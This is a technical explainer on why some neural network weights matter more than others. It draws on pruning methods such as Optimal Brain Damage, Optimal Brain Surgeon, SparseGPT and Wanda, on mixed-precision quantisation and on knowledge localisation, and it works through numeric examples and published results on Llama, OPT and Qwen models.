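# Unequal contribution of neural network parameters: evidence from pruning, quantisation and knowledge localisation

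## What it means for one parameter to contribute more than another

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers through many small adjustments that reduce the network's error on example data. A large language model has billions of weights, and some affect its behaviour far more than others. Engineers can set half the weights of some models to zero and lose almost no accuracy on standard tests, but zeroing a few well-chosen weights can leave the same kind of model unable to write a sentence.

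Researchers study this inequality in three main ways. Pruning removes weights, or larger parts, to make a network smaller. Mixed-precision quantisation stores some weights with fewer bits than others. Knowledge localisation looks for the parts of a network that hold a particular fact or skill. All three produce rankings of parts by importance. What a ranking measured determines whether it is valid for other uses, such as counting a model's parameters or deciding which weights to favour when merging two models.

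### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. *POP* (2026), a paper on pruning during inference, reports perplexity alongside question-answering accuracy to indicate how stable the pruned model's predictions are in general. Because perplexity is based on an average, damage confined to rare tokens hardly changes it.

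The neuron is the smallest working part of a neural network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Its output for a particular input is called an activation. A layer consists of many neurons side by side, and its weights form a matrix.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of blocks of the same design. *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes the block used in the Llama models, which contains seven large matrices. Four belong to attention, the step that moves information between tokens. The query, key and value matrices turn each token's vector into three new vectors. Each token then receives values from itself and the tokens before it, weighted by how closely its query matches their keys, and the output matrix maps the result back to the original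 width. Several attention heads do this in parallel.

The other three matrices form the MLP, which works on each token separately:

output = (SiLU(x·W_gate) ⊙ (x·W_up))·W_down

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. Each entry of the product is one MLP neuron. The up matrix produces a value for the neuron, the gate matrix determines how much that value is scaled, and the down matrix weights the result and adds it to each entry of the block's output. A neuron whose gate is near zero adds almost nothing to the output, even if its down-matrix weights are large.

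Attention and the MLP each add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which carries everything to later blocks. Li and Subramani (2026) describe it in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* as a shared channel through which any component can influence any later one. Because the outputs are added together, deleting a whole MLP removes one term and leaves the rest of the stream in place. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into one raw score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In this literature, "layer" can mean a whole block, its attention or MLP half, or a single matrix.

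### Four choices behind every ranking

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of AI models, defines the effect of changing a part S of a network f as

s(S, B) = average over inputs x in B of [ M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)) ]

The survey applies this to activations, but the same form works for weights. It requires a choice of output measure M, data B, replacement, and unit S. Without all four, "this weight contributes more than that one" is neither true nor false. Statisticians face the same difficulty with input variables. *Null importance* (2026) separates functional, statistical, risk-based and causal senses in which a variable can be irrelevant, and finds that they are not equivalent in general.

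A single neuron is enough to show how much turns on the choices. It extends a two-input example that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, used to motivate their pruning method, Wanda:

y = 3x₁ + 1.2x₂ + 0.4x₃

Suppose x₁ is 1 on one input in every 100 and 0 on the rest, x₂ is +1 or −1 equally often whatever x₁ is, and x₃ is always five times x₂. The table gives the effect of changing one weight at a time.

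| Change and measure | Weight on x₁ (3) | Weight on x₂ (1.2) | Weight on x₃ (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing, mean squared change in y, all inputs | 0.09 | 1.44 | 4 |
| Zeroing, largest change in y, all inputs | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Zeroing, mean squared change, only inputs with x₁ = 1 | 9 | 1.44 | 4 |
| Rounding to 3 bits, mean squared change, all inputs | 0 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Zeroing, then retraining the other two weights, mean squared change, all inputs | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

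When weights are ranked by the average effect of zeroing them, the largest comes last, because its input is almost always zero. It comes first if the ranking uses the worst-case effect, or if the data contain only the rare examples where its input is not zero. It comes last when weights are ranked by the effect of rounding, even on those rare examples. Under a common rule given by Ichikawa and colleagues, the spacing of the storage grid is the largest weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, where b is the number of bits. With three bits the spacing here is 1, so rounding leaves the weight of 3 unchanged but turns the weight of 0.4 into zero.

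The order reverses again if the remaining weights are retrained. After the weight on x₃ is removed, raising the weight on x₂ from 1.2 to 3.2 fully restores the output, because the two inputs move together. No change to the other weights can compensate for removing the weight on x₁. Measured contribution also depends on whether weights are removed singly or together. Zeroing the weights on x₂ and x₃ together gives a mean squared change of 10.24, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects.

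In real models, too, a weight's size alone is a poor guide to how much it contributes. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) zeroed about 1,500 weights with extreme values of weight times gradient in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Exact-match accuracy fell to nearly zero on most of their tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by gradient alone, did far less damage.

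### How much the choices matter in practice

In trained models, how much a group of parameters contributes depends heavily on how the output is measured. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B. Average multiple-choice accuracy went from 69.3 to 69.8 without the attention layers and to 64.3 without the MLP layers. On tasks where the model had to write its answer, the average fell from 22.3 to 13.2 without the attention layers and to 0.8 without the MLP layers. The eight attention layers therefore contribute nothing to the multiple-choice score but account for two fifths of the written score. Picking an option needs one comparison among a few scores, whereas in writing each token becomes input for the next, so early errors spread. On document retrieval, removing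 attention layers did more damage than removing MLP layers, lowering the score by 5.5 points rather than 2.1. This test used a version of Mistral tuned for retrieval, which may explain part of the reversal.

How much a set of weights appears to contribute can depend even on how answers are drawn from the model. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in nine languages. When the model always took its most probable next token, accuracy dropped from 46.9% to 37.8%. The share of questions with a right answer among ten sampled replies fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. This pattern has limits, as smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer at all.

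Most pruning methods use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to estimate which weights matter. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) pruned Llama-3-8B using Wanda with different calibration samples. After calibration on mathematics questions, the pruned model scored 22.94 on mathematics and 13.86 on code. After calibration on questions about code, it scored 16.21 on mathematics and 18.52 on code. Wanda does not change the weights it keeps, so these differences can only come from which weights it removed.

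A new dataset does not always produce a new ranking of parameters. Wang, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, estimated the influence of individual weights in Llama-2-7B on reading questions, exam questions and code. The patterns were similar across domains in roughly the first twelve layers and diverged in later ones. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that sensitivities averaged over a calibration set largely preserved the ordering obtained token by token. Because that comparison was made within one body of text, it does not show whether an ordering found on prose would also hold for code. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026), different calibration sets gave comparable results under mild pruning, but the results diverged as more layers were removed. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) suggests that some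 of the apparent disagreement between importance scores comes from distortion by the calibration data, because correcting for the distortion narrowed the gap between them.

How much a part of a network seems to contribute can depend on how it is removed. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared two methods in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model with 12 attention and 12 MLP layers. One replaced a layer's output with zeros, and the other replaced it with the layer's output from a different prompt. On questions of fact, the first MLP ranked ninth of the 24 layers under zeroing and first under swapping. In one case, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and swapping in the first MLP's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first place to 95th.

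Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why such results differ. Replacing a component's output deletes information, and researchers want to measure the effect of that deletion. But the replacement can also spoof later layers by giving them a value that indicates a different input or matches no input used in training. To limit spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. When the task was to complete sentences with the right name, the median component's loss under this constant was 11.1% of its loss under zeroing, so most of the loss measured by zeroing was caused by the zero value rather than the missing information.

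Rounding weights reduces accuracy less than removing them. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy losses under 5% from 4-bit storage, against 15–20% from pruning individual weights at a comparable level of compression. Rounding can also change which parts are chosen for removal. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, quantising Llama-2-7B to 4 bits before pruning changed two of the six layers that the method selected. A part's importance score therefore depends on the state of the network when the score is measured.

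Which parts appear to contribute most can depend on the unit measured. Li and Subramani looked for the parts responsible for six tasks in five models, using either whole attention heads and MLPs or single MLP neurons as units. With the larger units, the set found for a task covered a median of 88.6% of the parts that mattered on each example. Yet knocking out another task's set hurt performance almost as much as knocking out the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. With neurons, the set covered a median of only 3.9%, but performance on a task fell far more when its own neurons were knocked out than when another task's were. So it may be accurate to say that certain neurons do arithmetic, but nearly uninformative to say the same of the MLPs that contain them. A unit can also be a direction, which is a fixed combination of many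 weights that change together, and then no single weight need stand out.

Even when all four choices are fixed, contribution is hard to measure. Testing every part in turn takes a lot of compute, so researchers use estimates that need less. The two estimates that Li and Subramani compared had a rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same examples.

### What pruning, quantisation and localisation each hold fixed

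In pruning, the change is deletion, the data are usually general text, and the output is perplexity or accuracy on a set of standard tests. Sun and colleagues calibrated the Wanda pruning method on 128 passages of web text and zeroed half the weights in the linear layers of Llama-2-70B. Mean accuracy on seven tests fell from 67.08% to 67.03%; for the 7B model it fell from 59.71% to 56.24%. These figures measure the effect of removing a whole set of weights at once, so they do not show that each weight in the set had no effect. Similarly, the zero scores in the last row of the table do not show that x₂ and x₃ are both dispensable.

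Quantisation shows which weights can be stored at low precision. It keeps every weight but rounds it to a grid of permitted values, so most weights shift slightly, by at most half the grid spacing if they lie within the grid's range. Ichikawa and colleagues point out that two rounded matrices can be equally close to the original and still distort a layer's output by very different amounts, because the inputs are stronger in some directions than in others. *AMQ* (2025), a mixed-precision study, measured sensitivity by reducing one matrix at a time to 2 bits. It set aside the matrices whose sensitivity exceeded twice the median, which in Llama-2-7B were four matrices, or 1.8% of the total. These results concern small errors, and removing a weight may still harm the network even if rounding it does not.

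Localisation studies look for the parts that carry a particular fact or skill, and they deliberately use narrow data. Guo and colleagues scored each layer by the difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong answer at one position in the prompt. They state that the role they assign to a layer holds for that task, data and output, and is not a fixed label for the layer. A part can rank high in such a study but contribute little to ordinary text. It can also rank high because every task needs it, as with Li and Subramani's shared MLPs.

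An analyst who wants to weight parameters unequally makes the same four choices again, often without saying so. Someone might propose counting Llama-2-70B as a 35-billion-parameter model because half its weights can be removed. The evidence for that count comes from deleting weights, using web text and seven tests, but the count may be meant to predict how much the model can memorise or how well it will learn a new task. For an unequal result under one set of choices to justify unequal weights in an analysis that makes other choices, the ranking of parameters must at least hold under both. This should be tested, because in the neuron above, changing only the measure moved a weight from last place to first.

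## Scoring weights and pruning the lowest-scoring ones

Pruning a network weight by weight ideally requires knowing how much the loss would rise if each weight were set to zero. Testing billions of weights one at a time is impractical, so pruning methods use saliency scores to estimate the effect of each deletion. Most of the common scores come from the same approximation of the loss and differ in which terms they keep.

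### From the loss to a score

Let L(w) be the loss of a trained network with weights w, and suppose the weights change by small amounts δ. A Taylor expansion, cut off after the second-order terms, gives

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. A diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves as weight i alone changes. An off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much the effect of changing weight i depends on the value of weight j. Setting only weight i to zero means δᵢ = −wᵢ, so the predicted change in loss is −gᵢwᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ².

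Magnitude pruning, the simplest rule, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values and needs no data. According to the expansion, this is correct only if the gradient term is zero and the loss curves equally along every weight. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (early 1990s), Hassibi and Stork found that the second condition failed in every problem they examined.

A second score keeps only the gradient term and ranks weights by |gᵢwᵢ|. Wang and colleagues used this product to compare layers across domains, with the model's output in place of the loss. Training drives the average gradient of the loss towards zero, so in a fully trained network the product of a weight and its average gradient is close to zero for every weight. Taking the absolute value for each example before averaging prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. The score then estimates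 how strongly a weight affects individual examples, for better or worse, rather than the change in average loss.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, took the other route around 1990 and kept the curvature term. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the gradient vanishes, and that the loss was close to quadratic. They also assumed that deleting several weights costs the sum of deleting each one, which amounts to ignoring the off-diagonal entries of H. What remains is the score

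sᵢ = ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

A small weight can score higher than a large one if the loss curves steeply along it. Computing the diagonal second derivatives takes about as much computation as computing the gradient. Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network that read handwritten digits, which had 2,578 free parameters and was trained on about 9,300 images. Deleting the lowest-scoring parameters first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest first.

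Le Cun and colleagues also compared the sum of the scores with the loss that the deletions actually caused. The two agreed until about 800 parameters, or 30%, had been deleted. After that, the actual loss rose above the prediction. They attributed this partly to the off-diagonal terms they had omitted, which matter more as more weights are deleted.

Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, restores those terms and lets the surviving weights move. Among all the changes δ that set weight q to zero, it finds the one that raises the loss least. Minimising ½δᵀHδ subject to δ_q = −w_q gives

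cost = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq), with δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

where e_q is the vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. The first formula scores the weight, and the second tells every other weight how to compensate. If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is simply 1/H_qq and the cost reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage score.

A network with two weights is enough to see the difference. Let

H = [[2, 1.9], [1.9, 2]] and w = (1, 0.8)

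If the other weight stays fixed, deleting the first weight raises the loss by ½ · 2 · 1² = 1.00, and deleting the second raises it by ½ · 2 · 0.8² = 0.64. Deleting both raises it by ½wᵀHw = 3.16, nearly twice the sum, because the off-diagonal entries of H add 1.9 · 1 · 0.8 = 1.52. If the other weight can adjust, the single-deletion increases drop to 0.10 and 0.06. Deleting the first weight then moves the second from 0.8 to 1.75, which avoids nine tenths of the increase. Because the second weight now compensates for the first, deleting it as well would bring the total increase to 3.16.

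| How the weight goes | First weight (1) | Second weight (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed, other weight fixed | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Zeroed, other weight adjusts | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Zeroed after the other has gone and this one has adjusted | 3.10 | 3.06 |

If the off-diagonal entries were −1.9, the first two rows of the table would stay the same, but deleting both weights without any adjustment would raise the loss by only 0.12, less than deleting either one alone. Importance is therefore not additive, and summing the weights' individual scores can overestimate or underestimate the effect of deleting them together. A weight's importance also depends on the other weights. Deleting the first weight raises the loss by 1.00, 0.10 or 3.10, depending on what happens to the second.

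Hassibi and Stork compared three pruning methods on a nine-weight network trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each removed a different weight. Retraining could not bring the error back to zero after either of the first two deletions, but Optimal Brain Surgeon's automatic adjustment of the remaining weights restored perfect performance without retraining. On three small benchmark problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon kept 14 of 58 weights, 15 of 39 and 4 of 39 without losing accuracy.

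### Fisher information as a substitute for the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it, let alone inverts it. The usual substitute is the Fisher information matrix. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, define it as

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

where the inputs x come from the data, the outputs y come from the model's own predicted probabilities, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ is the average squared gradient for weight i. It is large when a small movement of that weight changes the predicted probabilities a lot. The Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the loss if the model's predicted probabilities match those in the data.

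Most people use the empirical Fisher, which replaces the model's outputs with the correct answers from the data. It needs only the gradients that training already computes. Putting its diagonal into the Optimal Brain Damage formula gives half the average of (gᵢwᵢ)² over examples. This curvature score therefore averages the squares of the same per-example products that the gradient score uses.

Critics of the empirical Fisher note that as a model's errors on its training data shrink to zero, the individual gradients should vanish, and so should the matrix, even though the true curvature does not. Singh and Alistarh replied that individual gradients did not vanish in the networks they trained. In an image classifier small enough for them to compute the full Hessian, the empirical Fisher had a similar pattern to the Hessian but a different overall scale. This is good enough for ranking weights,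 but predicting the size of the damage requires correcting the scale. In a larger network, they accurately predicted the loss along three pruning directions. They also found that keeping only the diagonal, as many methods do to save computation, can be surprisingly inaccurate, as the two-weight example suggests.

### SparseGPT and Wanda

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made the surgeon's calculation affordable for language models by changing what it measures. They treat each weight matrix W separately and try to keep its output on some calibration text close to the original output, minimising

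‖WX − ŴX‖²

where X holds the matrix's inputs and Ŵ is the pruned and adjusted matrix. For each neuron this error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula holds without approximation. The Hessian, up to a constant factor, is XXᵀ. It depends only on the inputs, and all the neurons in the layer share it.

The remaining obstacle is that each neuron needs its own inverse once different neurons have lost different weights, and a layer may have thousands of neurons. SparseGPT therefore goes through the inputs in a fixed order. When it removes a weight, it adjusts only the weights on later inputs, so every neuron can use the same sequence of inverses. The adjustment is less complete than in the original method, but it makes the computation feasible. Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters, in under four and a half hours on one graphics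 processor.

The Wanda method of Sun and colleagues, which the previous section used in several examples, goes one step further and ignores the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ. The diagonal entry for input j is ‖X_j‖², the sum of that input's squared values over the calibration text. The score for the weight from input j to neuron i becomes

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

and nothing adjusts afterwards. Wanda stands to SparseGPT as Optimal Brain Damage stands to Optimal Brain Surgeon, with a layer's output in place of the training loss. The three-input neuron in the previous section shows both. Its row for zeroing one weight at a time (0.09, 1.44 and 4) contains the squares of the Wanda scores per input example. Its row for zeroing and then retraining (0.09, 0 and 0) contains the surgeon's costs. Because two of that neuron's inputs always move together, XXᵀ has no inverse there, and SparseGPT adds a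 small constant to the diagonal to deal with such cases.

Input size matters so much in language models because a few features of the residual stream take values about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found these outliers in models with more than about six billion parameters. That work also found that zeroing the outliers badly damaged the models' predictions.

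Wanda's score is also related to the Fisher matrix. For a single token, the gradient for W_ij is the input x_j times the gradient for the neuron's output. If those two quantities vary independently, the second contributes the same factor to every weight of the neuron, and the diagonal Fisher score ranks the neuron's weights in the same order as Wanda. This equivalence fails when an input tends to be large on the tokens where the neuron's output matters most, which may be why gradients still help. *Wanda++* (2025) cites evidence that adding a gradient term improves on the Wanda score, and its own method uses gradients computed over one region of the network at a time.

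Wanda computes importance scores much faster than SparseGPT. In Sun and colleagues' timings for a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, Wanda took 5.6 seconds and SparseGPT took 1,353. Those 23 minutes are still short for a model that someone will run for months, although *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) calls SparseGPT's weight updates impractical at scale. For an analyst who wants importance scores but doesn't plan to prune, the more relevant difference is that SparseGPT's scores depend on which weights have already been removed and how the others have adjusted, whereas Wanda scores each weight independently of the others in its matrix.

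### How much of a network can go

Before large language models, researchers usually alternated between pruning and retraining. Frantar and Alistarh note that such methods easily remove 90% of the individual weights of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The lottery ticket hypothesis, from 2019, came out of this work. It holds that a network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that, trained by itself from those same weights, can match the accuracy of the whole network after training. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) report in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that the original procedure took too much computation to repeat on modern language models. In 2023, researchers studying "essential sparsity" instead applied a single round of magnitude pruning to trained models. The remaining weights were enough for a range of tasks, up to a level of sparsity that depended on the task's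 difficulty.

The choice of score was decisive for very large models. On OPT-175B, Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity (the share of weights set to zero) and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. SparseGPT reached 60% sparsity, removing more than 100 billion weights, with only a small increase in perplexity. Sun and colleagues then compared the methods on the first Llama models by removing half the weights in every linear layer, without retraining, and measuring average accuracy over seven tests.

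| Model | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy, magnitude | Accuracy, Wanda | Perplexity, unpruned | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 59.99 | 46.94 | 54.21 | 5.68 | 7.26 |
| Llama-13B | 62.59 | 47.61 | 59.33 | 5.09 | 6.15 |
| Llama-30B | 65.38 | 53.83 | 63.60 | 4.77 | 5.24 |
| Llama-65B | 66.97 | 62.74 | 66.67 | 3.56 | 4.57 |

Both teams concluded that larger models tolerate pruning better. The accuracy results support this, with the loss falling from 5.8 points in the smallest model to 0.3 in the largest, but the perplexity results do not. Wanda raised perplexity by 28% in both the 7B and 65B models. This means that the pruned models give the correct next token about a fifth less probability, on a geometric average. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changes because the correct option can remain the most probable even when its probability falls.

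In the OPT family, by contrast, the largest models lost almost nothing in perplexity at 50%, possibly because they had less training for their size. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 30-billion-parameter OPT model saw about 5.5 tokens of text per parameter, while the 33-billion-parameter Llama model saw about 42. A model that has learned less per parameter may have more parameters to spare, though neither team tested this.

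Removing half the weights is close to the limit without retraining. At 70% sparsity, Wanda left Llama-7B with a perplexity of 84.5. Letting the remaining weights adjust reduced this to 29.65, still five times the unpruned model's perplexity. The same adjustment made no difference at 50% sparsity. This fits what Le Cun and colleagues saw in their digit-recognition network, where interactions between weights became more important as more weights were deleted.

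Newer work has not changed that limit much. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing a Polish language model, still describes Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT. More recent models also seem to lose more accuracy at the same sparsity. In the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, pruning Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda reduced its greedy-decoding accuracy by a fifth, compared with a 6% reduction in average accuracy for Llama-2-7B in 2023. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to treat the 2023 figures as true of language models in general.

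All these results come from removing the same fraction of weights from every layer. An alternative is to remove fewer weights from the layers where they matter most. OWL, the best-known method of this kind, prunes less in layers with more outliers. Wang and colleagues tried a cruder version with Wanda. In Llama-2-7B they removed 45% of the weights in layers 2 to 17 and 55% in all the others, for a total of 50%. Perplexity improved from 6.46 to 6.38, and two other models improved by similar amounts. The effect on tests was mixed. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 34.4% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but fell from 77.7% to 73.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. These accuracies are weak evidence, since the same models scored only 51% to 56% on a test with two options per question, where guessing would score about 50%. The perplexity gain was consistent but small, and the experiment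 doesn't show how much a larger difference between layers would help at higher sparsity.

### Controls on the choice of weights

If a pruned network still works, the deleted weights were jointly dispensable, but deleting another set of the same size might have worked as well. The obvious way to test whether the score matters is to delete weights at random instead. When Le Cun and colleagues did this in their digit network, the results were too bad to fit on the same graph.

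Random deletion across the whole network is a weak baseline, however, because a score may outperform it only by removing fewer weights from fragile layers. A stronger control deletes the same number of weights from each layer as the score does, but chooses them at random within the layer. If that network performs just as well, the score is useful only for setting how many weights to remove from each layer.

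Sun and colleagues held even more fixed in their comparison. They removed half the weights of every linear layer in Llama-7B using each of three scores, and varied the group within which weights were ranked. One of the scores was SparseGPT's, used without that method's weight updates. The unpruned model's perplexity is 5.68.

| Weights compete within | Magnitude | SparseGPT score | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
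| The whole layer | 17.29 | 7.91 | 7.95 |
| One neuron's inputs | 13.41 | 7.41 | 7.26 |
| One input's connections to all neurons | 8.86 | 8.86 | 8.86 |

In the second row, every neuron loses exactly half its weights whichever score is used. The gap between 13.41 and 7.26 must therefore come from which weights were removed, not from how many each layer or neuron lost.

In the last row, the weights being compared share an input and therefore have the same input norm, so all three scores rank them by size alone and delete the same ones. Magnitude pruning, which uses no data, then closes most of its performance gap with Wanda. It fails on language models mainly because it compares weights whose inputs differ in scale. An analyst who has a model's weights but no text to run through it can still make some use of their sizes by comparing only weights that share an input.

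A different constraint gives similar evidence. Some graphics processors run faster if exactly two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Imposing this pattern still removes half the weights but limits which ones can be removed. When Wanda pruned half the weights of Llama-7B, perplexity was 11.53 with this restriction and 7.26 without it. The pattern forced Wanda to delete some high-scoring weights and keep some low-scoring ones, so this worsened the model's predictions.

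Retraining narrows these differences. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned both pruned models for up to three days on four processors, keeping the deleted weights at zero. The perplexity of the freely pruned model fell to 5.98 and that of the restricted one to 7.02, so the gap between them shrank from 4.27 to 1.04. Which weights are deleted matters less if the rest of the network can adapt. The "exclusive or" network was an exception, because a wrong deletion there could not be repaired.

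Changing the calibration data tests whether the weights a score ranks highly matter in general or only for one kind of text. The amount of data matters little, as Wanda's perplexity on Llama-7B was 7.66 with a single calibration passage and 7.26 with the usual 128. The kind of data can matter more. In the 2025 experiment described in the previous section, calibrating on mathematics or on code shifted the scores on those two subjects by several points. Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect with two question sets, BoolQ and SIQA (which concerns social situations). Calibrating on BoolQ gave the better BoolQ score in all three models they tried, but calibrating on SIQA gave the better SIQA score in only one.

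These controls support only a restricted form of the claim that particular weights matter. For a given kind of text, and without retraining, deleting some sets of weights harms performance far more than deleting other sets of the same size in the same neurons, and scores that take little compute can distinguish these sets. Because the controls compare sets, they don't show that a weight just above the cut-off contributes more than one just below it. The two-weight example shows why a weight's place in the ranking can change when another weight is deleted.

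### Damage that average scores hide

Yin and colleagues claim that small weights hold knowledge a model needs for difficult tasks, so pruning by magnitude hurts hard tasks first and easy ones later. They call this the "junk DNA hypothesis", after the stretches of DNA that biologists once dismissed as junk. If the hypothesis is right, weights are not redundant just because half of them can be removed with little loss in average accuracy.

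Task difficulty is hard to define, and Yin and colleagues used six definitions. Four vary a single task by changing the amount of fine-tuning data, the number of options in a multiple-choice question, the length of the supporting text, or the number of worked examples in the prompt. The other two compare different tasks, one by how far the model falls short of human performance and the other by whether it must produce a fact or only choose an option. Most of the tests used Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama. In every setting, the relative drop in performance after pruning grew with difficulty. The model could lose 14% of its weights and still answer exam questions as well as before when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none. On some tasks, removing as little as 10–20% of the weights caused a significant drop in performance.

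Part of this pattern may come from the scoring, because guessing earns 50% on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four. Suppose a model scores 70% on an easy version with two options and 50% on a hard version with four. If pruning reduced it to guessing on both, its relative loss would be 29% on the easy version and 50% on the hard one, although it had lost everything it knew in both cases. This problem does not affect the settings in which the model writes out its answer, such as the one that varies the supporting text.

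It is also unclear whether the result applies to unimportant weights or only to small ones. Magnitude is a poor measure of importance in language models, so the deletions may have included weights that a better score would have kept. But Yin and colleagues repeated most of the tests with SparseGPT and Wanda, which score weights better, and saw the same pattern. The better scores also helped more on easy tasks than on hard ones, which suggests that researchers have, in effect, tuned them to easy tasks.

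As compression increased, performance fell less steadily under quantisation than under pruning. Yin and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation that equals 1 if every step of compression makes performance worse. For questions without supporting text, the correlation was 0.996 under pruning and 0.799 under quantisation. For questions with a short supporting passage, it was 0.987 and 0.316. The correlation under pruning is close to 1 at every level of difficulty, so these figures do not by themselves show that pruning hurts hard tasks more.

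The most useful part of the study for anyone planning to fine-tune a model is a comparison of four ways to adapt RoBERTa, an older language model, to new tasks:

- fine-tune all the weights;
- fine-tune only the large weights and freeze the small ones at their trained values;
- delete the small weights and fine-tune the rest;
- delete the small weights, then let them grow back during fine-tuning.

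The two versions that kept the trained values did better than the two that deleted them, even when the deleted weights could regrow. Freezing the smallest 90% of the weights did not reduce performance on three simpler tasks, and freezing 70% made no discernible difference on three harder ones. So a weight may be necessary at its current value without needing to change. A pruning score estimates only a weight's importance for the model's present behaviour, which is separate from its importance for learning.

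Two other studies examined how pruning affects a model's knowledge of facts. In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) pruned about eleven models by magnitude, in steps from 10% to 90%. They tested BERT and similar models by having them fill in blanks in factual statements, such as a person's place of birth. Performance barely declined up to 30% sparsity and fell rapidly beyond 50%. They tested models that generate text, including Vicuna-7B, with yes-or-no and two-option questions. A model can do fairly well on those without recalling any particular fact, so these results are weak evidence about factual knowledge.

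Namburi and colleagues also pruned attention and MLP weights separately. At 30–50% sparsity, pruning the MLPs did more harm in BERT-like models, while pruning attention did more harm in text-generating models, even though attention has far fewer weights. He and colleagues found the reverse of this second result when they deleted whole layers from Mistral-7B. Removing some of a component's weights is a different intervention from removing the whole component, so the two need not produce the same ranking of components.

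Jin and colleagues designed their study to separate recall from other abilities. They pruned six models of up to 33 billion parameters with SparseGPT. For each task, they recorded the highest sparsity at which average accuracy over four of the models stayed within a relative 5% of its original value. In closed-book questions, the model must rely on its weights alone. In open-book questions, the prompt contains the answer. In overriding questions, the prompt contains a made-up, false answer, and the model must give it. In the last group of tasks, the model sees 32 labelled sets of numbers and must label another.

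| Task | Highest sparsity within a 5% loss |
|---|---|
| Closed-book, TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book, WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book, TriviaQA (881 questions) | 50% |
| Open-book, NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Overriding, DissentQA | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from examples | 60% |
| Learning a small neural network's rule | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree's rule | 70% |

Recall of facts therefore fails at about half the sparsity that the model can tolerate when the prompt contains the information. The strongest evidence is the contrast between closed-book and overriding questions, because both require a written answer that the model could hardly guess. The rule-learning tasks are less convincing. Two of them have only two possible labels, so guessing scores 50% and accuracy cannot fall far. To address the concern that these tasks are too easy, Jin and colleagues made one harder, until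 the models could barely learn it, and report that pruned models still kept up. But accuracy that is already close to guessing has little room to fall, so this check is inconclusive.

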